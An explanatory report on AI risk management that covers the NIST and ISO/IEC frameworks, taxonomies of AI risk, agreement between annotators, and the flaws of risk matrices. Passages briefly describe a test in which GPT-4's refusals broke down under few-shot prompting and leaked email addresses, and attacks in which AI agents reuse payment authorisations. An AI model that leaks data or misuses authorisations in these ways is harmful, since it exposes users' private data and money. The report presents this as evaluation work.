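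The profile covers only risks for which NIST found existing evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so an organisation assessing a current model needs newer evidence.

### A revision in progress

NIST has been revising the main framework, but no new version had appeared by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above the online *Executive Summary* (2023).

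The instruction most obviously applies to a category in the govern function about workforce diversity. If NIST also applied it to the generative AI profile, it would have to rewrite the entry on information integrity and perhaps the one on environmental impacts. A company could still assess both, because the framework is voluntary. But a company that copied NIST's list would stop checking for misinformation even though its chatbot had not changed.

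NIST is also extending the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

Newer federal documents may call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". President Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term in September 2026, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST now lists the framework on its *Super intelligence* topic page, but the new name does not change what an organisation has to do.

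### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO and the IEC cover AI risk in three standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI *management system*, the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI. The other two give guidance: ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, on assessing a system's impact on people. Organisations can be certified only against 42001, because the other two set no requirements that an auditor could check.

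*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. An organisation starts from its objectives, its legal obligations and its role as a developer or user of AI. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then assesses and treats its risks. The documents it produces include an AI policy, records of the assessments, a treatment plan and a "statement of applicability", which lists the chosen safeguards and justifies omitting any that appear in the standard's annex. The organisation then carries out internal audits and management reviews.

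ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. An organisation first describes its situation and chooses its risk criteria. It then identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, and compares the results with its criteria. This produces a set of rated risks and a plan for treating them. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an electricity supplier could record a false answer about disconnection mainly as a threat to its own reputation.

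Impact assessment focuses on the people an AI system affects. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance on how AI systems and their foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society. The supplier would start by describing the chatbot and its likely uses, and finish by documenting who might benefit or be harmed. ISO recommends assessing impacts from design through to monitoring after launch, and updating the assessment as needed. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) explains that the assessments should feed into the organisation's risk management. The guidance leaves the organisation to decide how serious an impact must be before it abandons a product.

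A 42001 certificate means that a certification body audited an organisation's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard's requirements. At the electricity supplier, auditors would look for a risk assessment method and evidence that staff use it and act on the results. They normally examine a sample of records, which might not include the chatbot's.

The certificate covers the process, not how harmful any product is. It does not give the chatbot a risk rating, or show that the chatbot's answers are accurate or that it belongs in a particular legal tier. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one sells a far more dangerous product. The standard calls for a method that can produce consistent and comparable results when an organisation repeats an assessment, but another organisation can use a different method.

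### Two suppliers, one chatbot

Two hypothetical electricity suppliers, Alder and Birch, have similar customers. They buy the same chatbot and follow the NIST framework and all three ISO/IEC standards. In testing, each finds that one in 100 conversations about payment problems contains a false statement, and each expects 20,000 conversations on that subject a year.

| Choice | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
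| Risks to rate | Confabulation, privacy, security | The same three, plus over-reliance and worse answers in some languages |
| Measure of likelihood | Per conversation: 1 in 100, "unlikely" | Per year: about 200 cases, "almost certain" |
| Measure of severity | The typical customer, who overpays and gets a refund: "minor" | The worst-affected customer, who loses her electricity: "major" |
| Overall rating | Low | High |
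| Acceptable level | Medium or below | Medium or below |
| Decision | Launch | Keep the chatbot away from payment problems until it improves |

Neither supplier has broken a rule, because NIST leaves the choice of metrics to human judgement and ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company set its own risk criteria. Following ISO/IEC 42005 should lead Alder to consider customers who depend on electricity for medical equipment. An auditor could reasonably object if Alder had never considered these customers, but would have less reason to if Alder had considered them, written down its reasons and still based its score on the typical customer.

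The two companies agree on the evidence. "Unlikely" and "almost certain" both describe the same error rate, but a reader who saw only the final ratings would probably conclude that Birch had bought a worse chatbot. The companies also happen to have the same risk tolerance. If Alder had rated the chatbot high, as Birch did, it could still have launched it by deciding to accept a high risk.

### What researchers found missing

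In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Responsible AI Risk Assessment* (2023), Xia, Lu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked for gaps of this kind by comparing 16 frameworks available in November 2022. These included a draft of NIST's framework and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Government agencies had published nine of the 16, and Microsoft one.

Thirteen of the 16 frameworks relied on questionnaires or checklists. The researchers concluded that the answers depended mainly on the assessor's subjective judgement, with little support from objective tools, and could therefore be biased. Only five frameworks specified how to reduce the risks that an assessor found, and four did not cover risk reduction. Only two briefly mentioned residual risk or new risks that the safeguards create. One of these included only the question, "Are there any residual risks?"

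Only the Dutch government's framework named the people who should take part in each step, and none detailed the resources required. The study examined documents, so it can show that the instructions allowed different answers but not how often assessors disagreed. Part of the study is also out of date, because NIST's final framework, published after the researchers' search, tells organisations to document residual risk and to check that a system's residual safety risk stays within their tolerance.

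Lee and colleagues, from the same agency, later tried to fill the gaps with a shared bank of questions. They argued that existing frameworks were too abstract for developers and didn't connect executives' questions with engineers' more detailed ones. They also wrote that they knew of no framework covering all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, although a table in the earlier study lists four as covering them all.

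The researchers took 382 questions from five of the frameworks, including NIST's and Canada's, and merged them into 293. They later added questions from the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Most are yes-or-no questions, which the researchers warn can encourage box-ticking unless assessors also ask for evidence.

Assessors who use a common question bank still have to judge which questions matter. When the team tried the bank on eight AI projects, they chose three to five questions for each ethics principle and tailored them to the project. With eight principles, that comes to 24 to 40 of the 293 questions.

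### The argument over discretion

One argument for discretion is that the same system carries different risks in different settings. If a furniture shop used the suppliers' chatbot, a false answer might send a customer home to wait for a sofa on the wrong day, but it would not leave anyone without electricity. A framework that forced the shop to adopt Birch's rating would waste the shop's money. NIST wrote its framework for organisations of every size and sector. Experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, as NIST notes, so a compulsory scale could lock in a bad method.

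General procedures may also last longer than detailed rules. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) point out that the EU drafted the AI Act before generative AI became prominent. They recommend combining general processes with detailed requirements for specific, well-understood problems. They base this on professional experience, and four of the five authors worked at Google when they contributed, so they know the work from inside a company that has to comply.

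The case against this approach is that nobody can compare the results. A customer cannot use Alder's and Birch's ratings to choose the safer supplier, and a regulator cannot use them to decide which company to inspect. Nobody can add the ratings up either, which matters because NIST's generative AI profile warns that when many organisations rely on the same model, they can all fail in the same way. If 20 suppliers bought this chatbot and rated it on 20 different scales, nobody could work out from their files how many households it might mislead.

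The frameworks allow organisations more discretion than differences in context justify. A furniture shop and an electricity supplier should reach different ratings because their contexts differ, but that doesn't explain why two similar suppliers should describe the same error rate in opposite words. The suppliers could report likelihood in the same units and still set their own tolerances.

Allison-Hope and colleagues also suggest a common basis for judging severity, taken from the UN's principles on business and human rights: how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether it can be put right. Alder would then have to record that a refund can correct a bill but cannot undo the harm of a night without medical equipment. The companies could still weigh the three criteria differently, but a reader could see where they disagreed.

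Industry regulators can narrow the choices further. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has given its examiners a framework that covers customer service and other uses of AI. The framework includes definitions of risk tiers and a method for sorting systems into them, though the OCC labels both "illustrative".

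## How lists of AI risks are built and how reliably they sort risks

Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical electricity suppliers, began with different lists of risks, with three on Alder's and five on Birch's. Either could have used a published taxonomy instead of writing its own list. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found 74 documents that set out general frameworks of AI risk, all but five of them published after 2020. The researchers distinguish 24 kinds of risk, of which the frameworks covered eight on average and between one and 20 individually.

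A company that adopts a single list of AI risks inherits its gaps. Those gaps depend largely on whether the compilers drew on research, laws and company policies, reports of past incidents, or their own audits.

### Lists drawn from research

One of the most cited lists comes from the AI company DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gathered risks from AI ethics, linguistics, race and gender studies and other fields, and added some from news reports and their own experience. They sorted 21 risks into six areas:

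- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- automation, access and environmental harms

Researchers marked each risk on the list as "observed" or "anticipated". Such a list can include harms that no one has suffered yet, which are hard to identify from incident reports.

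Weidinger and colleagues finished their list in summer 2021 and left out risks that depended on abilities they thought were several years away. They also excluded models that combine language with vision or robotics, and harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label the data. A company that applies the list to a 2026 agent that reads a screen and clicks buttons is using it outside its intended scope.

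In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, which they found by searching a computing database and following citations. They recorded the harms each one described and grouped similar harms, usually under the most cited term. This gave five themes: representational harms (such as demeaning stereotypes), allocative harms (such as unfairly denied loans), quality-of-service harms (a product that works worse for some people), interpersonal harms and harms to society.

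Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" in their search terms because these concepts already dominated the field. This partly built two of their taxonomy's five themes into the search. The method is better at showing what researchers discuss than at finding what they have overlooked. Shelby and colleagues themselves warn that a taxonomy can draw attention to some issues at the expense of others.

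### Lists drawn from laws and company policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) drew its list of risks from eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. Its researchers read the policies line by line and did not use language models, in case the models invented entries. They extracted 314 risk types and arranged them in 45 categories, 16 groups and four broad classes.

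The comparison shows which risks each company has told its users to avoid. Every developer's policies mentioned harassment and privacy violations. Only Stability AI specifically covered non-consensual nudity, which the EU banned AI systems from producing two years later. No company covered harm to workers, such as undue surveillance, although a 2023 White House order did. This may be partly because these policies are mostly rules for customers and so cover little of the harm that a company or an employer causes in the ordinary course of business.

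The total of 314 entries overstates the variety of risks. The researchers combined each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, which produced 72 entries. They did the same with discriminatory acts and protected characteristics, which produced 60 more. Privacy and discrimination make up 42% of the list because of this counting method, so the percentage doesn't show how much harm they cause.

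A list compiled from laws and company policies also reflects lawmakers' aims. Some entries, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese rules, and the researchers say that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. Such a list omits any harm that those laws and policies don't mention.

### Lists drawn from incidents

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, spent a year labelling about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, used this experience to build a framework with only a few fixed parts.

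*Tangible* harm is harm that an outsider can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income. *Intangible* harm, such as distress, usually cannot be observed directly. A case is a "harm event" if harm definitely occurred, a "near-miss" if harm was imminent but did not occur, and a "harm issue" if harm did not occur but reasonably could have. Harm counts as AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI's behaviour.

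Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because reasonable people often disagree about intangible harm. They give the example of a child who comes across a violent video. An observer can see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. Over 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, worked on the taxonomy and wanted terms that the general public could use. It has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. The types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political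 and economic, and environmental.

A taxonomy built from incidents reflects harms that have happened to people, but it depends on someone reporting them. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers and deployers have little incentive to publicise their own failures. A small harm to many people, such as slightly worse loan offers for thousands of customers, is also unlikely to make the news.

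*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) raises another difficulty. One of the database's taxonomies records the technical failure behind each incident, but some incidents in the database harmed people without any technical failure.

### Lists drawn from audits

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, built its risk taxonomy from its audits. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that almost all published taxonomies only name the risks. Theirs has 70 subcategories in ten categories, and they designed it so that an auditor can attach a test to each entry.

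They demonstrate this with leaks of personal data. The entry lists three ways a leak can happen: a model reveals details that someone put into the conversation, repeats details from its training data, or passes one customer's data to another. For the first, the team used published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when shown no examples of such a disclosure, 51% when shown one, and 84% when shown three.

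Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, then uses the worst to give the model an E, the lowest grade. The most useful finding is that the model's refusals held up against a plain request but broke down under light pressure, and an average leak rate of 45% would have hidden this.

The approach makes missing tests visible. For example, the entry has an empty slot for leaks between customers because Eticas has no test for them yet. But auditors examine one client's system at a time, which makes it hard to see harms that many systems cause together. None of the ten categories is specifically about jobs or economic inequality. Outsiders also cannot check most of the grading, because Eticas discloses its severity thresholds in full only for worked examples.

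### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects existing lists of AI risks to try to fill the gaps in each one. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched an academic database and seven preprint servers. They also followed citations and asked experts what they had missed. This produced 17,288 records.

Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from their decisions and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when several signs, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, suggested that few relevant ones remained. They never looked at 9,343 records. Of the 91 documents they read in full, 43 qualified. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

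To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors and places. The researchers excluded documents about a single type of risk. They then copied each risk into a database as the original document presented it.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository's first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. The fourth, from December 2025, has 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. The number of separate dangers is smaller, because if ten frameworks each list leaks of private data, the database gains ten entries.

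The researchers classified the entries in two ways. For each, they started with an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the entries with it, revised it to accommodate those that didn't fit, and repeated this until every relevant entry had a place. They developed the *causal taxonomy* from a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and used it to classify each risk by three questions.

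| Question | Answers, with their share of entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system (42%), a human (38%), other or unclear (21%) |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes, intentional (35%); no, unintentional (35%); otherwise unclear |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment (13%), after deployment (62%), both or unclear (25%) |

The researchers acknowledge that the first question simplifies matters, because many risks come from the way people and AI systems interact.

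The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, divided into the 24 kinds of risk mentioned above.

1. Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment, toxic content and worse performance for some groups.
2. Privacy and security: leaks of sensitive information and attacks on AI systems.
3. Misinformation: false information and the loss of a shared sense of reality.
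4. Malicious actors and misuse: propaganda and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud and manipulation.
5. Human-computer interaction: overreliance and loss of human autonomy.
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm: concentrated power, worse jobs, devalued human work, racing between developers, weak governance and environmental damage.
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations: systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, the welfare of AI systems themselves, and risks from several AI systems interacting.

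About 13% of the entries did not fit the domain taxonomy, either because they lacked detail or because they did not describe a risk. One framework, for instance, listed "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' list, and its first six domains still resemble that list's six areas. The researchers added a seventh because many entries about unsafe or unreliable AI did not fit the first six. They admit that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular view of the risks. It also means that two taxonomies may have similar categories only because one was based on the other.

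The repository is most useful for finding what a list has missed. Only 7% of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, so a company that runs a team of AI agents would probably not find that risk in the list it picked. The repository doesn't record likelihood or severity, so the company cannot use it to judge how much to worry. Researchers can also use it to compare other texts. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that its team and CSET have mapped over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, sectors and other features.

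### One dangerous answer, three labels

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot wrongly tells her the combination is safe, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

| Taxonomy | Where the case goes | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation harms: material harm from false or poor information | The answer was wrong |
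| AIR 2024 | Operational misuses: advice in heavily regulated industries | The chatbot gave medical advice |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Physical: personal health deterioration | The woman fell ill |

All three labels are correct, and NIST's list would add a fourth, confabulation. But the labels depend on different facts. If the chatbot's answer had been right, the first and third would not apply. The second still might, because it is based partly on OpenAI's policy, which prohibits tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, even if the advice is accurate. If a pharmacist had stopped the woman in time, Abercrombie and colleagues would call the harm "potential", and Hoffmann and Frase would probably call it a near-miss.

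The case is easy to classify in the MIT repository's causal taxonomy because an AI system caused the harm unintentionally after deployment. It is harder to classify in the domain taxonomy, where it could go under false information, overreliance (whose description mentions medical emergencies) or lack of capability. The repository's coders have to choose only the most relevant category.

The label a team chooses affects what the company does next. A team that logs the case as misinformation will probably work on the chatbot's accuracy, while a team that logs it as regulated advice may block medical questions altogether. A manager who searches the log for physical injuries will find the case only if the team logged it as a physical injury.

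### How often people choose the same label

Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people each flag 10% of incidents as serious. Even if they flagged them at random, they would agree on 82% of incidents, mostly by both leaving them unflagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agree on 91% of incidents, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. *Krippendorff's alpha* uses a similar scale and can handle more than two people. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

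*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of harm labels, classifying 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. Two researchers labelled the incidents separately, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 before the two settled their differences.

Three other studies asked people to apply different kinds of categories. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers labelled five AI security incidents. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on AI models in seven categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted breakdowns in a service that runs AI models into four root causes.

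| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause of a breakdown | kappa 0.89 |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Scores for reports, after and at a model's release | alpha 0.83 and 0.75 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | alpha 0.73 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Features of a security incident | 0.65 to 0.78 |
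| Jiao and colleagues | Main failure behind the harm | alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to apply a "worst-case" flag | kappa 0.58 |

The figures come from different tasks and measures, so small differences between them mean little. No result for harm labels reaches 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional.

Their coders disagreed most about categories with debatable boundaries, such as improper use and malicious use. Classifications also depend on the coding rules. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers recorded a loss of rights and freedoms because he had no physical injury. The rules allow only one code for harm to the individual, so another assessor could reasonably have put his fear first and recorded psychological harm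 instead.

The engineers had an easier task because they had four categories, a written rulebook that two raters had tested and revised, and a question that usually has a factual answer. Their result rests on only 31 incidents, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.00. In the security study, the coders disagreed most on the fields about harm. Two of the three coders had much less background than the third, which the researchers took as a sign that coders need guidelines.

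Annotators can still disagree when they have written definitions. CSET's taxonomy for the AI Incident Database was partly meant to reduce variation between annotators, but the database's editors list that variation among the main lessons from using it. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to reduce it through repeated testing. Between February and April 2024, they made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They used software to calculate alpha, a measure of agreement, for each incident, and revised definitions where annotators had disagreed.

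They had not yet tried the taxonomy on anyone outside the group. The coders in Jiao and colleagues' study also belonged to the research team. People who have spent months discussing a set of categories probably agree on how to apply them more often than a compliance officer and an engineer seeing them for the first time, so the published figures may overstate how much agreement to expect in ordinary use.

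Agreement can be far lower when people judge how likely or severe a harm is. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers foresee harms, seven raters scored 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

### When a language model does the sorting

A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository, discussing it with the team where relevant. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably, and no one has published an agreement figure for such users.

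Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) provide the closest substitute in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They needed an automatic classifier to compare developers' stated risks with real incidents, so they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the definitions of the seven domains and had it classify the risks in an earlier version of the repository. Its classification matched the human coder's 83% of the time. That would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80 if the seven domains were equally common, but they aren't, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

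Many of the mismatches were debatable because the domains overlap. One entry describes the risk from "an ideal system if used for a purpose unintended by its creators". The repository files this under AI system safety, but GPT-4o classified it under malicious actors and misuse. Another entry covers how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o classified it under misinformation and the repository files it under discrimination, but privacy would have been just as defensible.

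Rao and colleagues' other checks suggest how much the overlap matters. When they labelled 50 risks by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 84%. But when they reviewed the labels GPT-4o had given their whole catalogue, they found fewer than 1% to be wrong. The samples differ, but the method of checking probably explains much of the gap. A person who chooses a label from scratch may pick a different one from the model, while a reviewer who sees the model's choice only has to decide whether it is acceptable.

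An auditor who checks a company's risk records by reading the existing labels could be misled in the same way. She might accept nearly all of them, even if she would have chosen differently in one case out of six if she had assigned the labels herself.

Automatic labelling does not always work this well. In the security study, agreement between the automated coding and the human coders was about 0.55, while agreement among the human coders averaged 0.71. That was in 2024, and current models may do better, but they still have to pick one label when two are correct.

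### One vocabulary or several

In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) aim to make risk records readable by software. Their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is a formal model for describing an AI system's use, its risks and how they relate. The team took the terms for these descriptions from the AI Act and from ISO and IEC standards, and collected them in the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). If providers used both, a regulator could search thousands of files for hiring tools with discrimination recorded as a risk.

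Such a vocabulary is hard to keep up to date. The team followed the AI Act through seven versions before it became law, and the EU then amended it in July 2026. The delayed European standards may not use quite the same terms as the Act. AIRO and VAIR also leave out general-purpose models, whose risk management the Act treats differently. To make the two last longer, the team has merged them into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the web standards body W3C maintains.

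A common vocabulary would reduce confusion about what AI risk terms mean. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Hoffmann and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository report very different numbers of incidents, probably because they define harm and collect cases differently, so readers can't tell from the totals alone which is more accurate.

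Different users need different categories. Jiao and colleagues found that general taxonomies treat psychological harm as one broad category, so they added types such as sexualisation, compulsive use and dependency. A company that makes talking toys needs those distinctions, unlike a bank's fraud team. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a specialised list might be better for people in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics. Abercrombie and colleagues quote a UN advisory body that called a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand", but they still think a clear general taxonomy is worth attempting.

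Some projects link separate lists instead of replacing them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their entry on leaks of personal data to seven other frameworks and grade each link. The entry is an exact match for entries in four of them, including AIR 2024 and the MIT repository, a close match for NIST's data privacy risk, and a narrow match for one provision of the AI Act. Linking works when two lists divide the subject in the same way, but it would work less well for the painkiller case, because "misinformation" and "advice in heavily regulated industries" overlap without either containing the other.

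Even with a shared vocabulary, one company could record that case as misinformation and another as overreliance. Both AIRO files would be valid, but a search for either term would find only one of them.

Hoffmann and Frase's proposal, in which each organisation adds its own documented categories to a small common core, looks more practical. The limited agreement figures also support this approach, since people agreed most when they had a few categories and a factual question. The core could record what the system did, who was affected, whether the harm actually occurred and whether an outsider could verify it.

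Organisations could then attach any number of their own labels, as Abercrombie and colleagues allow their annotators to do. A careful assessor would attach more labels than a hurried one, so totals for each label would still be hard to compare. But anyone who disagreed with the labels could re-sort the cases using the recorded facts.

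## How likelihood and severity become a risk rating

After a company lists the ways its AI system could hurt people, it has to rate each one. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that the choice of meaning can change the rating.

### Probability of what event, over what period

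A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, or over about 40% of the region. In the last two cases, it is almost certain to rain somewhere at some time.

Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that a probability means little until someone specifies the event. If each conversation with a chatbot independently has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 18% over 20,000 conversations and 95% over 300,000. The two electricity suppliers, Alder and Birch, reached opposite ratings partly because Alder estimated the chance of harm per conversation and Birch estimated it per year.

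Harms that nobody has yet observed are also difficult to rate. Suppose a supplier tests its chatbot in 1,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. If it uses the observed rate as the probability, the risk is zero, however severe the harm would be. A more cautious assessor would use the highest rate reasonably compatible with the test. At 95% confidence, that is about 3 in 1,000, or about 60 dangerous answers in a year of 20,000 conversations.

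With only 100 test conversations and no failures, the observed rate would still be zero, but the cautious estimate would rise to about 3%, or roughly 600 dangerous answers a year. A company can therefore get a good rating from the observed rate by testing very little, whereas using the cautious estimate gives it a reason to test more. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make it harder for a company to pick the most convenient one. They acknowledge, though, that measuring probability is already expensive for small companies.

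### Severity to whom, and in what unit

The severity of a harm depends on whose point of view the assessor takes. Losing a house may harm its owner by much more than its market price. European judges may consider how serious a harm is for the person, for a group or for society as a whole, and the three can differ.

Money works as a common unit for harms such as damaged property or lost business. The European Commission concluded in its original impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money, but courts sometimes award money for such harms. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, EU judges ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. That amount covers one person's claim, and nobody has a comparable figure for damage to democracy or the rule of law.

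Many organisations avoid the problem by using an ordinal scale, such as 1 to 5, on which a higher number means a worse harm. The scale can rank harms, but its steps have no fixed size, so arithmetic with the numbers can be misleading.

### Three ways to combine them

The most familiar rule is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity, then add up the results to get the system's *expected risk*. The table applies the multiplication to three harms that a supplier's chatbot could cause, using invented numbers.

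| Harm | Chance in a year | Severity | Chance × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong bill, later refunded | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| A false answer that leaves someone on medical equipment without power | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| A leak of every customer's payment details | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

Multiplying likelihood by severity ranks the wrong bill first. A worst-case rule uses only severity and ranks the leak first. A *severity-first* rule sets a minimum severity, say 100, and uses probability only for harms that reach it. This rule excludes the wrong bill and ranks the medical case above the leak, because 8 is more than 1.

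Multiplying likelihood by severity can give a catastrophe a low rating if it is unlikely enough. The worst-case rule can overrate risk, since an assessor can imagine a disaster for almost any general-purpose system. The severity-first rule avoids estimating probabilities for minor harms, but it can overlook a minor harm that affects a great many people.

Gasiola and colleagues also describe a probability-first rule, which would keep only the wrong bill in this example if the cut-off were 10%. They stress that the order of the steps matters, which is true when only the first quantity has a cut-off of its own. If both quantities had fixed cut-offs, the same harms would remain whichever cut-off the assessor applied first.

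Some security researchers use averages instead. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, averages a conventional severity score with a score for features such as autonomy and memory, both on a scale from 0 to 10. It then multiplies the average by 0.97 because the researchers had only demonstrated the attacks and not seen them in real use.

One of the attacks reuses a customer's payment authorisation. Its conventional score is 8.9, which is "high", and its agent score is 4. The combined score is 0.97 × (8.9 + 4) / 2, or 6.3, which is "medium". If several agents can reuse the authorisation at once, the agent score rises to 5 and the combined score to 6.7, which is still medium. The agent score is supposed to reflect how agents amplify a threat, but averaging it with the conventional score lowered this attack's rating from high to medium.

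### What a risk matrix does to the numbers

Organisations often skip these calculations and use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor picks a band for each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating, often as a colour or the product of the two bands' scores. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations used these grids in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions.

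Suppose a matrix gives a likelihood of 1–10% a score of 2 and a likelihood of 10–50% a score of 3. It gives harm to 100–1,000 people a severity score of 3.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 9% | 11% |
| Likelihood score | 2 | 3 |
| People harmed if it happens | 900 | 110 |
| Severity score | 3 | 3 |
| Matrix score | 6 | 9 |
| Expected number of people harmed | 81 | 12 |

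The matrix ranks B, an 11% chance of harming 110 people, above A, a 9% chance of harming 900, although A's expected harm is almost seven times as large. B gets a higher likelihood score because 11% falls in a higher band than 9%, but both risks get the same severity score because 110 and 900 people fall in the same band.

Other numbers can produce the same reversal. In the cell that scores 6, expected harm can be anything from 1 person (1% of 100) to 100 people (10% of 1,000). In the cell that scores 9, it ranges from 10 to 500. The matrix could therefore rank any two risks in the wrong order if both have an expected harm between 10 and 100 people. Cox calls the loss of detail within a cell "range compression", and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices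 Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes one of Cox's examples of such a reversal, involving fuel leaks and a military safety standard.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more likely harms are the less severe ones. Risks A and B are such a pair. If every pair an organisation compared were like them, the matrix would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. The risk management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such correlations are common, because many projects face a mix of frequent small problems and rare large ones. AI products seem to face the same mix.

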